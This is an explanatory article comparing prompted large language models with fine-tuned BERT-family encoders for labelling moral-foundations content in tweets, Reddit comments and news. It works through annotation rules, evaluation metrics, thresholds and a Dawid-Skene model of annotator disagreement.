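# Zero-shot large language models and fine-tuned small encoders as classifiers of contested moral content

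## Two ways to classify moral language, and how they are scored

Text classification means assigning labels, such as "spam" or "complaint", to pieces of writing. People almost always agree on some labels, but they disagree more about whether a post appeals to fairness, expresses hatred or endorses a false claim, because the answer depends partly on the reader. Researchers, social media platforms and AI developers need these contested labels for far more texts than people could read.

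Two kinds of software can classify moral language. A large language model (LLM) is a general model that generates text, and a user can tell it in words what to classify. This is called zero-shot prompting if the user gives it no labelled examples. A small encoder is a model of the BERT family, with roughly 60 to 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which turns a text into numbers from which a program can compute a label. An encoder first needs fine-tuning, which is further training on texts that people have already labelled for the task. Most published comparisons of the two tested LLMs older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so each result applies to the model tested and not to LLMs in general.

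### Five kinds of moral concern

Much research on moral language takes its labels from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory as a description of how people moralise that takes no position on who is right. The theory holds that moral judgments are mostly quick intuitions with several innate sources, which each culture shapes differently. The original version has five of these sources, called foundations. Each has a virtue and a vice, so a post that condemns cruelty and a post that praises kindness both count as care. The example posts below come from *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025).

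| Foundation | What it concerns | Example post |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Kindness to those who suffer; harm | "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" |
| Fairness | Justice and equal treatment; cheating | "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income" |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group; betrayal | "Stand with our troops - they sacrifice everything for our freedom" |
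| Authority | Respect for leaders and tradition; subversion | "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation" |
| Sanctity (some papers write purity) | Keeping body and spirit clean; degradation | "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" |

Real posts are usually harder to classify. The annotators' coding guide in Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues' *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* discusses a message that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". The message is plainly moral, but a secular liberal who wrote it would probably mean women's rights, which is fairness, while a conservative Christian would probably mean sanctity, and the text doesn't show which is meant. Annotators also have to decide how literally to read a post. In one of the guide's examples, someone threatens to murder a dog because it is too cute,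 which mentions harm but doesn't express it. Other texts fit two foundations at once, such as a prayer for somebody else's recovery.

Hoover and colleagues chose not to train their annotators until they stopped disagreeing over such cases. They argue that a moral label has no objective standard, only some degree of consensus, and that training people to agree hides weak consensus instead of removing it. That seems right, and it creates a problem for all the scores that follow. Each score compares a classifier's output with reference labels, which are usually called "ground truth" even though a handful of annotators can only show how far they agree.

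### How each classifier reaches a label

The earlier approach was to count words from a list. In one widely used list, "father" adds a point to authority and "mother" adds a point to care. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, found that the three common lists share few words and that the single word "refuses" was enough to mark a long post about a sister's addiction as authority.

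Their own classifier, Mformer, is an example of a fine-tuned encoder. It consists of five copies of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, one for each foundation. When a tweet goes into the care model, a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker at the front. The model takes at most 510 tokens of text, so the end of a very long post has no effect. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then rework these vectors in sequence, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from the tokens on both sides of it. The word "murder" therefore gets different numbers beside "too cute" than it does in a crime report.

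After the last layer, Mformer keeps only the vector at the front marker, which by then draws on the whole text. A small output layer turns its 768 numbers into two totals, *a* for "care is present" and *b* for "care is absent". A formula called softmax converts the totals into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = −0.3, the score is about 0.82. The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. The tweet gets the label "care" if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9.

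The weights that produce *a* and *b* come from fine-tuning. For each labelled text, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotators' label. A score of 0.82 gives a penalty of 0.20 if the annotators said yes and 1.71 if they said no. The program then adjusts all the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole training set several times. Nguyen and colleagues trained on nine tenths of about 87,000 texts and tested on the rest.

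Zero-shot prompting changes no weights. Skorski and Landowska sent each text separately, along with an instruction, to three LLMs from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They told the model to act as an expert in moral psychology, named Haidt's theory, and asked it to answer "true" or "false" for each of five pairs, such as care/harm and fairness/cheating, depending on whether the text expressed values of that kind. The LLM generated its response token by token, and a program extracted the five true-or-false answers.

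This gives all five labels in one query but no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. A researcher who wants more cautious labels has to reword the instruction. Generation is also partly random. Skorski and Landowska kept the randomness low but did not remove it, so the same tweet can get a different label on a second try. Sometimes a query returns no label at all. In side experiments, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the Twitter data as abusive or sexual, though such refusals affected less than 1% of the texts for the three models in the main study.

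The two methods also work from very different information. Mformer was trained on about 78,000 examples of how annotators applied the labels, while the LLM's prompt contains only the name of a theory and five pairs of words. The training given to human annotators shows how much the prompt leaves out. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) put students through two months of lectures, readings and practice rounds, and their coding guide settles cases that nobody could work out from a label's name. Calling a politician "a good guy" is a moral judgment, but the guide files it under "thin morality", a category for approval or blame that points to no particular foundation. Nguyen and colleagues then counted thin morality as a "no" for all five foundations. An encoder can learn a convention like that from examples, even if no one writes it down, whereas an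 LLM with a short prompt has only what its general training contained about the theory.

The training examples reflect the annotators' quirks as well as their expertise, which gives the encoder an advantage in the usual in-domain test, where the test texts come from the same source as the training data. The same people labelled both, so when the encoder reproduces one of their quirks, its answer counts as correct. An LLM could interpret a post sensibly and still be marked wrong. Out-of-domain tests, on texts from a different source, remove much of that advantage.

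### The three main corpora

Most of the data come from three collections of labelled texts. The agreement figures in the table are the lowest and highest values that Skorski and Landowska report across the five foundations.

| Corpus | Texts | Source | Annotators | Agreement (PABAK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 35,108 tweets | Seven topics, among them Black Lives Matter, #MeToo, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US election | 13 trained students, at least three per tweet | 0.52 to 0.71 |
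| Reddit | 16,123 comments in the paper, 17,886 in the released data | 12 forums on US politics, French politics and everyday life | 27 trained students at first, then the best five; at least three per comment | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| News | 1,010 articles | Ten outlets, from Breitbart to The Huffington Post | 854 crowd workers, of whom 557 finished | 0.33 to 0.44 |

Agreement on these corpora looks far worse when measured by kappa, the more familiar statistic, than by PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa). Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two annotators each mark 5 texts out of 100 as sanctity, and 2 of those are the same, they agree on 94 texts, the 2 they both marked and the 92 they both left alone. But two people who say "no" 95% of the time would agree on 90.5 texts by chance, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. PABAK sets chance agreement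 at one half, which gives the same pair 0.88. For purity in the Twitter corpus, Hoover and colleagues report a kappa of 0.16 and a PABAK of 0.91. Both numbers are correct, but the PABAK mostly reflects how easily people agree that an ordinary tweet has nothing to do with purity, and is a poor measure of whether they pick out the same few tweets that do.

The annotators were also unrepresentative of the public. Ten of the 13 on the Twitter corpus placed themselves on the liberal side, and the Reddit group leaned liberal too and came from richer families than average. In *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021) built the news corpus mainly to produce a better word list. They reasoned that if moral judgment is fast and intuitive, a large, lightly trained crowd should capture it better than a few experts. They instead recruited people to match the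 US population by gender and party, assigned each person one foundation per article, and asked them to highlight the passages that reflected it.

Annotators agreed much less on the news corpus than on the other two. The task itself may explain some of this, since a worker could have left a sentence unhighlighted after considering it or simply skimmed past it. Nguyen and colleagues split the articles into sentences and counted a sentence as positive if a highlight touched any part of it. They suspect that this procedure is why their classifier did worst on news.

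All three teams also picked texts that were likely to be moral, because a random sample would have contained too few. For each topic, for example, Hoover and colleagues took the 500 tweets closest in meaning to each virtue and vice, plus 500 more typical ones. Moral language is therefore more common in the corpora than on the platforms.

### Turning three opinions into one label

Training and scoring usually need one label per text, but each text has labels from several annotators. One tweet in the Twitter corpus, tagged #alllivesmatter, warns of a "race war being engineered and financed" in America. Two annotators marked it as harm, and the other marked it as care and fairness. Harm is the vice of the care foundation, so all three chose care, but only one chose fairness. The tweet is therefore a positive example of fairness under the inclusive rule, which requires only one annotator, and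 a negative example under the majority rule. The rule, chosen before the test, determines whether a classifier that answers "fairness" is scored as correct.

Hoover and colleagues used the majority rule, as did Trager and colleagues, but both accepted half the votes as enough, so two out of four counted as a yes. Nguyen and colleagues used the inclusive rule because they think annotators are more likely to overlook a moral appeal than to imagine one, and because the majority rule would have left them with much less training data.

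The choice of rule greatly changes the share of comments that count as positive. In the Reddit corpus, the majority rule makes 12.6% of comments positive for care and 2.0% for purity. In the slightly larger released version, the inclusive rule makes 26.5% positive for care and 9.8% for purity.

Suppose that every text has a true answer, and that each of three annotators misses 40% of the texts that contain a foundation, wrongly marks 5% of the texts that don't, and errs independently of the others. The inclusive rule then misses only 6% of the true cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), but it wrongly labels 14% of the other texts as positive. If 20 texts in 100 truly contain the foundation, more than a third of the inclusive positives are mistakes. The majority rule wrongly labels under 1% of the texts without the foundation, but it misses 35% of the true cases. So Nguyen and colleagues can be right about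 how annotators err and still have many false positives in their reference labels. Statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability offer an alternative to both rules.

### The scores, on 100 texts

Suppose now that the majority rule has labelled 100 texts, 20 of them positive for fairness, and that a classifier gives these answers:

| | Classifier says yes | Classifier says no |
|---|---|---|
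| Reference label yes (20 texts) | 16 | 4 |
| Reference label no (80 texts) | 8 | 72 |

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 88%. That sounds good until one notices that a program that always answers "no" would get 80%. Hence the more specific measures:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive: 16 of 24, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of truly positive texts that the classifier flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
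- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. It stays low if either one is low.
- **Macro-F1** averages F1 over the classes. Treating "no" as a class of its own gives that class an F1 of 0.92, and the average is 0.83.
- **The false negative rate** is the share of positives missed: 4 of 20, or 20%. It always equals one minus recall.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of negatives wrongly flagged: 8 of 80, or 10%.
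- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the shares that the classifier gets right among positives and among negatives: (80% + 90%) / 2, or 85%.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of texts that truly belong to the class. If the classifier's error rates stay the same but only 20 of 1,000 texts are positive, it finds 16 of them and wrongly flags 98 others, so precision drops from 67% to 14%. Since the corpora contain more moral language than everyday posts do, precision measured on them is probably higher than it would be on everyday posts.

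The reference labels affect the scores just as much. If 14 of the 80 negatives in the 100-text example had one vote for fairness, the inclusive rule would count them as positives. If the classifier had flagged 6 of those 14, its precision would rise to 22 of 24, or 92%, and its recall would fall to 22 of 34, or 65%. With the same answers, the classifier would seem to miss too many texts rather than flag too many.

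For a classifier that gives scores, precision and recall also depend on the threshold. When Nguyen and colleagues labelled the top-scoring 20% of their test texts as authority, precision was 0.72 and recall 0.48. Labelling the top half instead lowered precision to 0.51 and raised recall to 0.85. AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, doesn't require choosing one. It equals the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 20 positives and 80 negatives above form 1,600 pairs, and a classifier that ranks 1,440 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.9. Mformer reached 0.83 to 0.85 on its own test set, depending on the foundation. A prompted LLM that answers only "true" or "false" leaves many pairs tied, and if each tie counts as half a correct ranking, its AUC equals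 its balanced accuracy.

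## Fine-tuned DeBERTa against prompted models on tweets and Reddit comments

Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison on moral language in *MoralBERT*, and their main result has held up fairly well. They fine-tuned BERT on tweets, Reddit comments and Facebook posts about vaccination, and compared it with GPT-4, which they prompted with a one-sentence description of each moral foundation. They scored virtues and vices separately, so care and harm were two labels. On texts from the same three sources as the training data, the best version of BERT reached an average F1 of 0.48, against 0.31 for GPT-4. But when they trained BERT only on Twitter and Reddit and tested it on Facebook, it lost its lead, scoring 0.24 against GPT-4's 0.25.

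The in-domain gap probably overstates BERT's advantage over GPT-4 a little. The annotators of the Reddit comments had not recorded whether each comment expressed a virtue or a vice, so Preniqi and colleagues added those labels using VADER, a program that rates how positive a text is. BERT could learn how VADER assigns labels from the training data, which GPT-4 had no access to.

Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned ‘Small’ LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with fine-tuned models on four political tasks, and the fine-tuned models scored higher on all four. A fine-tuned RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.90 at judging whether *New York Times* coverage of the economy was positive or negative, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4. The gap was much larger for judging whether a tweet supported Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the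 US Supreme Court, where a fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.93 and the best LLM, Claude 3 Opus, scored 0.57. Fine-tuning also needed fairly few labels, since RoBERTa's gains levelled off somewhere between 200 and 500 training texts.

One of the four results looks wrong, though. Asked whether German political texts expressed anger, the three LLMs were right only 15 to 20% of the time. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, and reversing every LLM answer would have raised accuracy to 80 to 85%, not far below the fine-tuned models' 87 to 89%. A mix-up of the two labels somewhere between the prompt and the scoring seems much more likely than Bucher and Martini's explanation that the task was too specialised for prompting.

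### The 2025 test

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) has the most detailed comparison on moral foundations. It came out in July 2025, a month before the pair's study of three LLMs, the one whose prompt the previous section described. They used 34,987 tweets from the Twitter corpus and 17,886 comments from the Reddit corpus. They merged each virtue with its vice, counted thin morality as no foundation, and applied the inclusive rule, so one annotator's vote was enough to assign a foundation to a text. Under that rule, 31% of the tweets but only 11% of the comments count as expressing loyalty. For sanctity, the shares are 22% and 10%.

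Their encoder was DeBERTa-v3-base, Microsoft's more recent relative of BERT. They froze its first two layers, trained the rest for three passes over the data, and held back a fifth of each corpus for the in-domain test. For the out-of-domain test, they trained the model on one corpus and scored it on the other.

The paper compares the fine-tuned DeBERTa with five LLMs: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. They were chosen partly for price, and two were the cheap models of their day, at 15 and 25 cents per million input tokens. Each LLM labelled the texts once with a simple prompt and once with a longer one that encouraged it to find more moral foundations and to mark all that applied. The paper includes neither prompt, which is a pity because much depends on the wording.

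The table gives F1 for each foundation. The LLM columns show the best LLM in each row, which was always Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4.

| Corpus and foundation | DeBERTa, same corpus | DeBERTa, other corpus | Best LLM, simple prompt | Best LLM, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: care | 0.706 | 0.615 | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Reddit: fairness | 0.643 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.567 |
| Reddit: loyalty | 0.542 | 0.392 | 0.402 | 0.357 |
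| Reddit: authority | 0.590 | 0.495 | 0.460 | 0.453 |
| Reddit: sanctity | 0.439 | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.345 |
| Twitter: care | 0.787 | 0.703 | 0.668 | 0.675 |
| Twitter: fairness | 0.780 | 0.630 | 0.685 | 0.683 |
| Twitter: loyalty | 0.700 | 0.536 | 0.427 | 0.513 |
| Twitter: authority | 0.742 | 0.603 | 0.516 | 0.592 |
| Twitter: sanctity | 0.671 | 0.509 | 0.420 | 0.502 |

The paper's results for o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku with the longer prompt on Reddit are unusable. They are identical to three decimals on every measure, so somebody must have copied one model's rows over the other's. Neither model would have been the best LLM in any row, so the table above doesn't depend on these results.

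Skórski and Landowska conclude that LLMs systematically under-detect moral content, that prompting can't fix this, and that fine-tuning remains superior. The fine-tuned DeBERTa in the first column scores higher than the LLMs in all ten rows, by 0.08 to 0.19 even against the better of the two prompts. The evidence for their other two claims is weaker.

### Why the LLMs missed so much loyalty and sanctity

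With the simple prompt, the five LLMs missed between 25% and 48% of the texts labelled care, and between 54% and 90% of those labelled loyalty or sanctity. GPT-4o-mini was the worst, finding about one in ten of the Reddit comments that an annotator had marked as either loyalty or sanctity.

The inclusive rule can explain much of this. Trager and colleagues report that 3.7% of the Reddit comments are positive for loyalty and 2.0% for sanctity under the majority rule, compared with 11.1% and 9.8% under the inclusive rule. So about two thirds of the loyalty positives in this test, and four fifths of the sanctity positives, are comments that most annotators did not mark.

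Imagine a program that reproduced the majority's labels without a single error. Scored against the inclusive labels, it would miss about 67% of loyalty and 80% of sanctity, and its F1 would be about 0.50 and 0.34. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 54% and 70%, with F1 scores of 0.40 and 0.33. Its sanctity score is therefore nearly what perfect agreement with the majority would earn. For care, where about half the positives have majority support, the imaginary program would get 0.64, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 0.62. (The pair's next paper, in which Skorski and Landowska re-scored LLMs with a model of annotator disagreement, itself ties the low recall to the inclusive rule.)

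This doesn't mean that the LLMs were reproducing the majority's labels. A program that did so would have no false positives, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 flagged sanctity in 6% of the comments that no annotator had marked. On Reddit, these false positives outnumbered the comments it correctly flagged. The encoder's lead also persists under the majority rule. Trager and colleagues used majority labels on Reddit, and a fine-tuned BERT scored 0.62 on care and 0.45 on loyalty, while the better of two prompted LLMs scored 0.41 and 0.21. Those LLMs, Llama 3 and Ministral, had only 8 billion parameters each, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger ones.

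"Under-detection" also describes the Reddit results poorly. Recall divided by precision gives the number of texts a classifier flagged for every text that the reference labels count as positive, because both measures have the number of correct flags as their numerator. For Claude Sonnet 4 with the simple prompt, that ratio on Reddit is 1.31 for loyalty and 0.86 for sanctity. The model flagged more comments for loyalty than the inclusive rule did, but still missed over half of the positives because it flagged different comments. On Twitter the ratios are 0.52 and 0.68, so "under-detection" is accurate there.

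Human annotators have trouble with the same foundations. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) found that annotators of the Twitter corpus agreed noticeably less on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness. When they added a layer to a fine-tuned BERT to account for who had supplied each label, macro-F1 for predicting individual annotators' labels rose from 0.56 to 0.73 on purity, but only from 0.70 to 0.75 on fairness. Much of the apparent noise in the purity labels therefore comes from individual annotators' consistent habits. Unlike an LLM given a general instruction, DeBERTa could learn such habits from its training examples.

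### What the longer prompt changed

For the two Claude Sonnet models, the longer prompt worked much like a lower threshold. They said yes more often, so recall rose and so did false positives. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved furthest:

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Positives missed | Negatives wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: loyalty | 71% → 44% | 7% → 27% | 0.398 → 0.513 |
| Twitter: sanctity | 67% → 42% | 8% → 21% | 0.407 → 0.502 |
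| Reddit: loyalty | 58% → 26% | 9% → 35% | 0.381 → 0.318 |
| Reddit: sanctity | 70% → 43% | 7% → 20% | 0.323 → 0.345 |

The longer prompt improved the classification of loyalty on Twitter but worsened it on Reddit, mostly because loyalty is less common in the Reddit comments. Per 1,000 tweets, it found about 83 more of the 306 loyalty tweets but added about 137 false alarms. Per 1,000 Reddit comments, it found about 36 more of the 111 loyalty comments but added about 228 false alarms. Precision on Reddit fell from 0.35 to 0.20, so four out of five flags were wrong by the reference labels.

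In the most extreme case, the longer prompt made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels nearly useless. On the simpler question of whether a Reddit comment expressed any moral foundation, the model missed only 2% of the moral comments but also flagged 79% of the comments in which no annotator had marked a foundation.

GPT-4o-mini responded differently to the longer prompt. On Twitter it applied the authority label less often, so misses rose from 60% to 77% and false positives fell from 20% to 6%. For sanctity, misses fell from 84% to 78% and false positives from 10% to 3%, while precision rose from 0.33 to 0.69. Moving a threshold can't reduce both kinds of error, so the wording must have improved which tweets the model picked. Its F1 on fairness rose from 0.36 to 0.56.

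These gains seem to contradict the paper's text, which gives the largest improvement in F1 as 0.078 and describes the benefit of prompting as minimal. Its Twitter results include several improvements above 0.1, such as o4-mini's rise from 0.28 to 0.45 on loyalty. The results suggest that the prompt had a large effect, which helped or hurt depending on the model and the corpus, and that no LLM matched the in-domain encoder.

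Skórski and Landowska also removed the recall-raising instructions from the longer prompt, and the LLMs then gave fewer labels. They take this as evidence that LLMs inherently under-detect moral content and lack a nuanced understanding of it. That doesn't follow, because the guide for the Twitter corpus's student annotators also has to specify how readily to read morality into an ambiguous message, and students with a stricter guide would presumably have given fewer labels too. How generously to label is part of the definition of the task, and the simple prompt may just have left it out.

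### The encoder on the other corpus

Fine-tuning an encoder requires labelled texts, and often the only ones available come from a different source. The second column of the first table covers this situation, and the comparison with prompted models comes out differently there. On Reddit care, the encoder trained on tweets scores 0.615 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.616. On Twitter fairness, the encoder trained on Reddit scores 0.630 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.685.

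It's a little generous to the LLMs to take the best one in each row after seeing the results, so consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, averaged over the five foundations:

| Average F1 | DeBERTa, same corpus | DeBERTa, other corpus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.584 | 0.490 | 0.467 | 0.457 |
| Twitter | 0.736 | 0.596 | 0.533 | 0.593 |

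With the simple prompt, the encoder's lead shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02 on Reddit and from 0.20 to 0.06 on Twitter. With the longer prompt, Claude and the out-of-domain encoder are tied on Twitter. Most of the remaining lead comes from loyalty, authority and sanctity. On fairness, the two are about tied on Reddit, and Claude leads by about 0.05 on Twitter.

So most of the "moral gap" in the paper's title comes from the encoder's training on labelled texts from the same source as the test texts. That advantage is real and worth the expense of labelling, but it is not a limit on what LLMs can recognise. The out-of-domain test was also fairly easy. The two corpora share a theory, several researchers and much of their approach to training annotators, so an encoder might well lose more on texts that a separate group had labelled. Experiments with Mformer and with an LLM method called MoVa test that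 more widely.

### Scores from more than one threshold

Another problem is that DeBERTa's recall and false negative rate often don't add up to 1, as they must by definition and as they do for every LLM in the paper. On Reddit sanctity, the paper reports a recall of 0.566 and a false negative rate of 0.131, but that false negative rate would mean a recall of 0.869.

The two figures probably come from different thresholds. At a low threshold, DeBERTa missed 13% of the sanctity comments and wrongly flagged 29% of the others. At a higher threshold, it missed 43% but had better precision and a better F1. The paper doesn't explain how either threshold was chosen. One of its measures is the average of the two error rates, so a reasonable guess is that one threshold was chosen to minimise that average and the other to maximise F1.

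Each threshold is legitimate by itself, but no single working classifier achieves both sets of numbers. DeBERTa misses 13% of sanctity comments at one threshold, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 70%, and reaches an F1 of 0.44 at the other, compared with Claude's 0.33. At the threshold with the low miss rate, DeBERTa's F1 would be about 0.38. For the version trained on tweets, it would be 0.34 instead of 0.39, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.345 with the longer prompt.

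When positives are common, F1 favors classifiers that answer yes often. Labeling every tweet "loyalty" would give an F1 of 0.47 under the inclusive rule, higher than all five LLMs with the simple prompt and four of the five with the longer one. On whether a tweet has any moral content, always answering yes gives about 0.88, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4. If a classifier outputs scores, its threshold can be set to maximize F1. An LLM that outputs only "true" or "false" has no threshold to adjust, so how readily it answers "true" depends on the prompt.

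The LLMs seem to have had less chance to be tuned than DeBERTa. They got two prompts, each used for both corpora and all five foundations. To tune them more fairly, the researchers could have asked each LLM for a rating from 0 to 100, or read off the probability it gave to "true", and then set a threshold for each foundation. They could also have tried several prompt wordings on a separate set of labelled texts.

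This doesn't matter very much for the in-domain comparison, because we can set thresholds aside and compare how many positives each classifier found at a similar false positive rate. On Reddit sanctity, DeBERTa's better F1 implies a false positive rate of about 11%, at which it found 57% of the positives. Claude Sonnet 4 with the longer prompt found 40% at almost the same false positive rate, 12%. On Twitter loyalty, DeBERTa found 73% of the positives and wrongly flagged 16% of the negatives, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 56% and wrongly flagged 27%. Skórski and Landowska make the same argument by plotting the LLMs as single points, which fall below the encoder's curve. The argument is sound and is the best evidence in the paper.

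DeBERTa's advantage over the prompted models doesn't consistently hold when it has been fine-tuned on the other corpus. On Twitter fairness, the Reddit-trained encoder and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each found 71% of the positives, but the encoder wrongly flagged 32% of the other tweets and Claude only 20%. On Reddit care, the Twitter-trained encoder and Claude Sonnet 4 with the longer prompt perform about equally well. When true positive rate is plotted against false positive rate, Claude falls almost exactly on the line between the encoder's results at its two reported thresholds. On Reddit sanctity, the encoder still does better.

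The choice of threshold also matters more out of domain. Choosing a good one for Reddit requires labelled Reddit comments, which a researcher working without labels doesn't have. A threshold carried over from the training domain can fit the new texts poorly. When Trager and colleagues trained BERT on Reddit and tested it on Twitter, its recall on fairness was 0.23 and its precision 0.76, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for a BERT trained on tweets. A threshold too high for the tweets would produce this large drop in recall and small drop in precision. So might the Reddit corpus's division of fairness into equality and proportionality, which may leave out some of what the Twitter annotators called fairness. If Skórski and Landowska used the test labels to pick their out-of-domain thresholds, the results in the second column of the table are somewhat better than a user could expect.

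The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on a third set of labelled texts, the validation set, and keep it fixed during the test. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), a study of 19 personal and social values in news articles and party manifestos, did this. It used a threshold of 0.18 for every run of DeBERTa, and reported that the best value on the validation set, 0.20, would have raised macro-F1 on that set by only 0.0007. A threshold so far below the default of 0.5 also shows how badly that default can suit rare labels.

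### Newer LLMs

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of LLMs released in 2026 against the human labels of the Twitter or Reddit corpus. Fu and Rizoiu (2026) used both corpora in *Less Is Moral* in September 2026, but they compared their own classifier with older LLMs such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

The closest evidence comes from *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to sort thousands of short, model-generated value phrases into the five moral foundations plus liberty. The paper then compared GPT-5.4's answers on 13,848 phrases with the consensus of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 agreed with the consensus 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, slightly higher than the agreement among the other three (0.63). These LLMs evidently apply the theory's categories in similar ways.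 But a phrase that names a value is much easier to sort than an angry tweet, and the check used no human labels, so all four models could be making the same mistakes.

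## The same data re-scored with a model of annotator disagreement

In July 2025, Skórski and Landowska concluded that LLMs systematically under-detect moral content. A month later, in *Beyond Human Judgment*, they reported that LLMs miss far less moral content than people do. Both papers use the Twitter and Reddit corpora and test Claude Sonnet 4. The second adds the news corpus, cut into 54,867 segments, and two more LLMs, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Most importantly, it replaces the inclusive rule for reference labels with a statistical model that estimates how likely each text is to express each foundation.

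### How the model estimates a true label

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes, even when nobody knows the correct entry.

Applied to one moral foundation, the model supposes that every text has a true label, yes or no, which nobody observes. Each annotator has an error table with the probability of each answer for each true label. For a yes-or-no question, two numbers determine the table. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the chance of saying yes when the true label is yes. Specificity is the chance of saying no when the true label is no. The probability that text *i* has true label *k* is then

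Pr(true label of *i* is *k*) ∝ π_k × θ_1(*k*, y_i1) × θ_2(*k*, y_i2) × …

Here π_k is the share of all texts with true label *k*, y_ij is annotator *j*'s answer for the text, and θ_j(*k*, y) is the probability that annotator *j* answers y when the truth is *k*. The sign ∝ means that the results for yes and no must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that 20% of texts express fairness, and that three annotators each have a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.95. One says yes to a text and the other two say no:

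- If the text expresses fairness: 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.0272
- If it doesn't: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0361

The probability that the text expresses fairness is 0.0272 / (0.0272 + 0.0361), or 43%. The same calculation for other votes gives:

| Annotators who say yes | Inclusive rule | Majority rule | Dawid–Skene model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | No | No | 5% |
| One | Yes | No | 43% |
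| Two | Yes | Yes | 92% |
| Three | Yes | Yes | 99% |

A single yes is such strong evidence because these annotators often miss fairness but rarely see it where there is none. A yes is nine times as likely for a text that expresses fairness as for one that doesn't, while a no is only 1.7 times as likely for a text without fairness as for one with it.

Nobody knows the error tables or the prevalence either. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from a guess at the true labels, estimates each annotator's error table as if the guess were correct, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats. An annotator who repeatedly says yes when everybody else says no gets a low estimated specificity, so that annotator's yes votes count for less. Skorski and Landowska fitted the same kind of model with a faster optimiser and added a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. Without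 such an assumption, a solution with every true label reversed and every annotator usually mistaken would fit the votes equally well.

### How the reference changes an LLM's error rates

Now let an LLM label the texts in the example. Suppose that it truly misses 15% of the positives and wrongly flags 15% of the negatives, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the annotators' mistakes. Its measured error rates would be:

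| Reference labels | Positives missed | Negatives wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 15% | 15% |
| Inclusive rule | 43% | 18% |
| Majority rule | 19% | 24% |

Under the inclusive rule, 41% of the texts labeled positive have that label only because an annotator made a mistake, and the LLM's correct negative classifications of these texts are scored as misses. The majority rule labels more than half of the texts that truly express fairness as negative, so the LLM's correct positive classifications of those texts are scored as false alarms.

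Claude Sonnet 4's actual results changed even more. In each cell below, the first figure is from July, with the inclusive rule and the simple prompt, and the second is from August:

| Claude Sonnet 4 | Twitter: missed | Twitter: wrongly flagged | Reddit: missed | Reddit: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 58% → 15% | 14% → 25% | 57% → 17% | 14% → 17% |
| Care | 25% → 7% | 34% → 36% | 32% → 5% | 19% → 15% |
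| Fairness | 32% → 9% | 20% → 26% | 49% → 12% | 20% → 27% |
| Loyalty | 68% → 20% | 8% → 19% | 54% → 9% | 10% → 20% |
| Sanctity | 65% → 8% | 10% → 12% | 70% → 8% | 6% → 10% |

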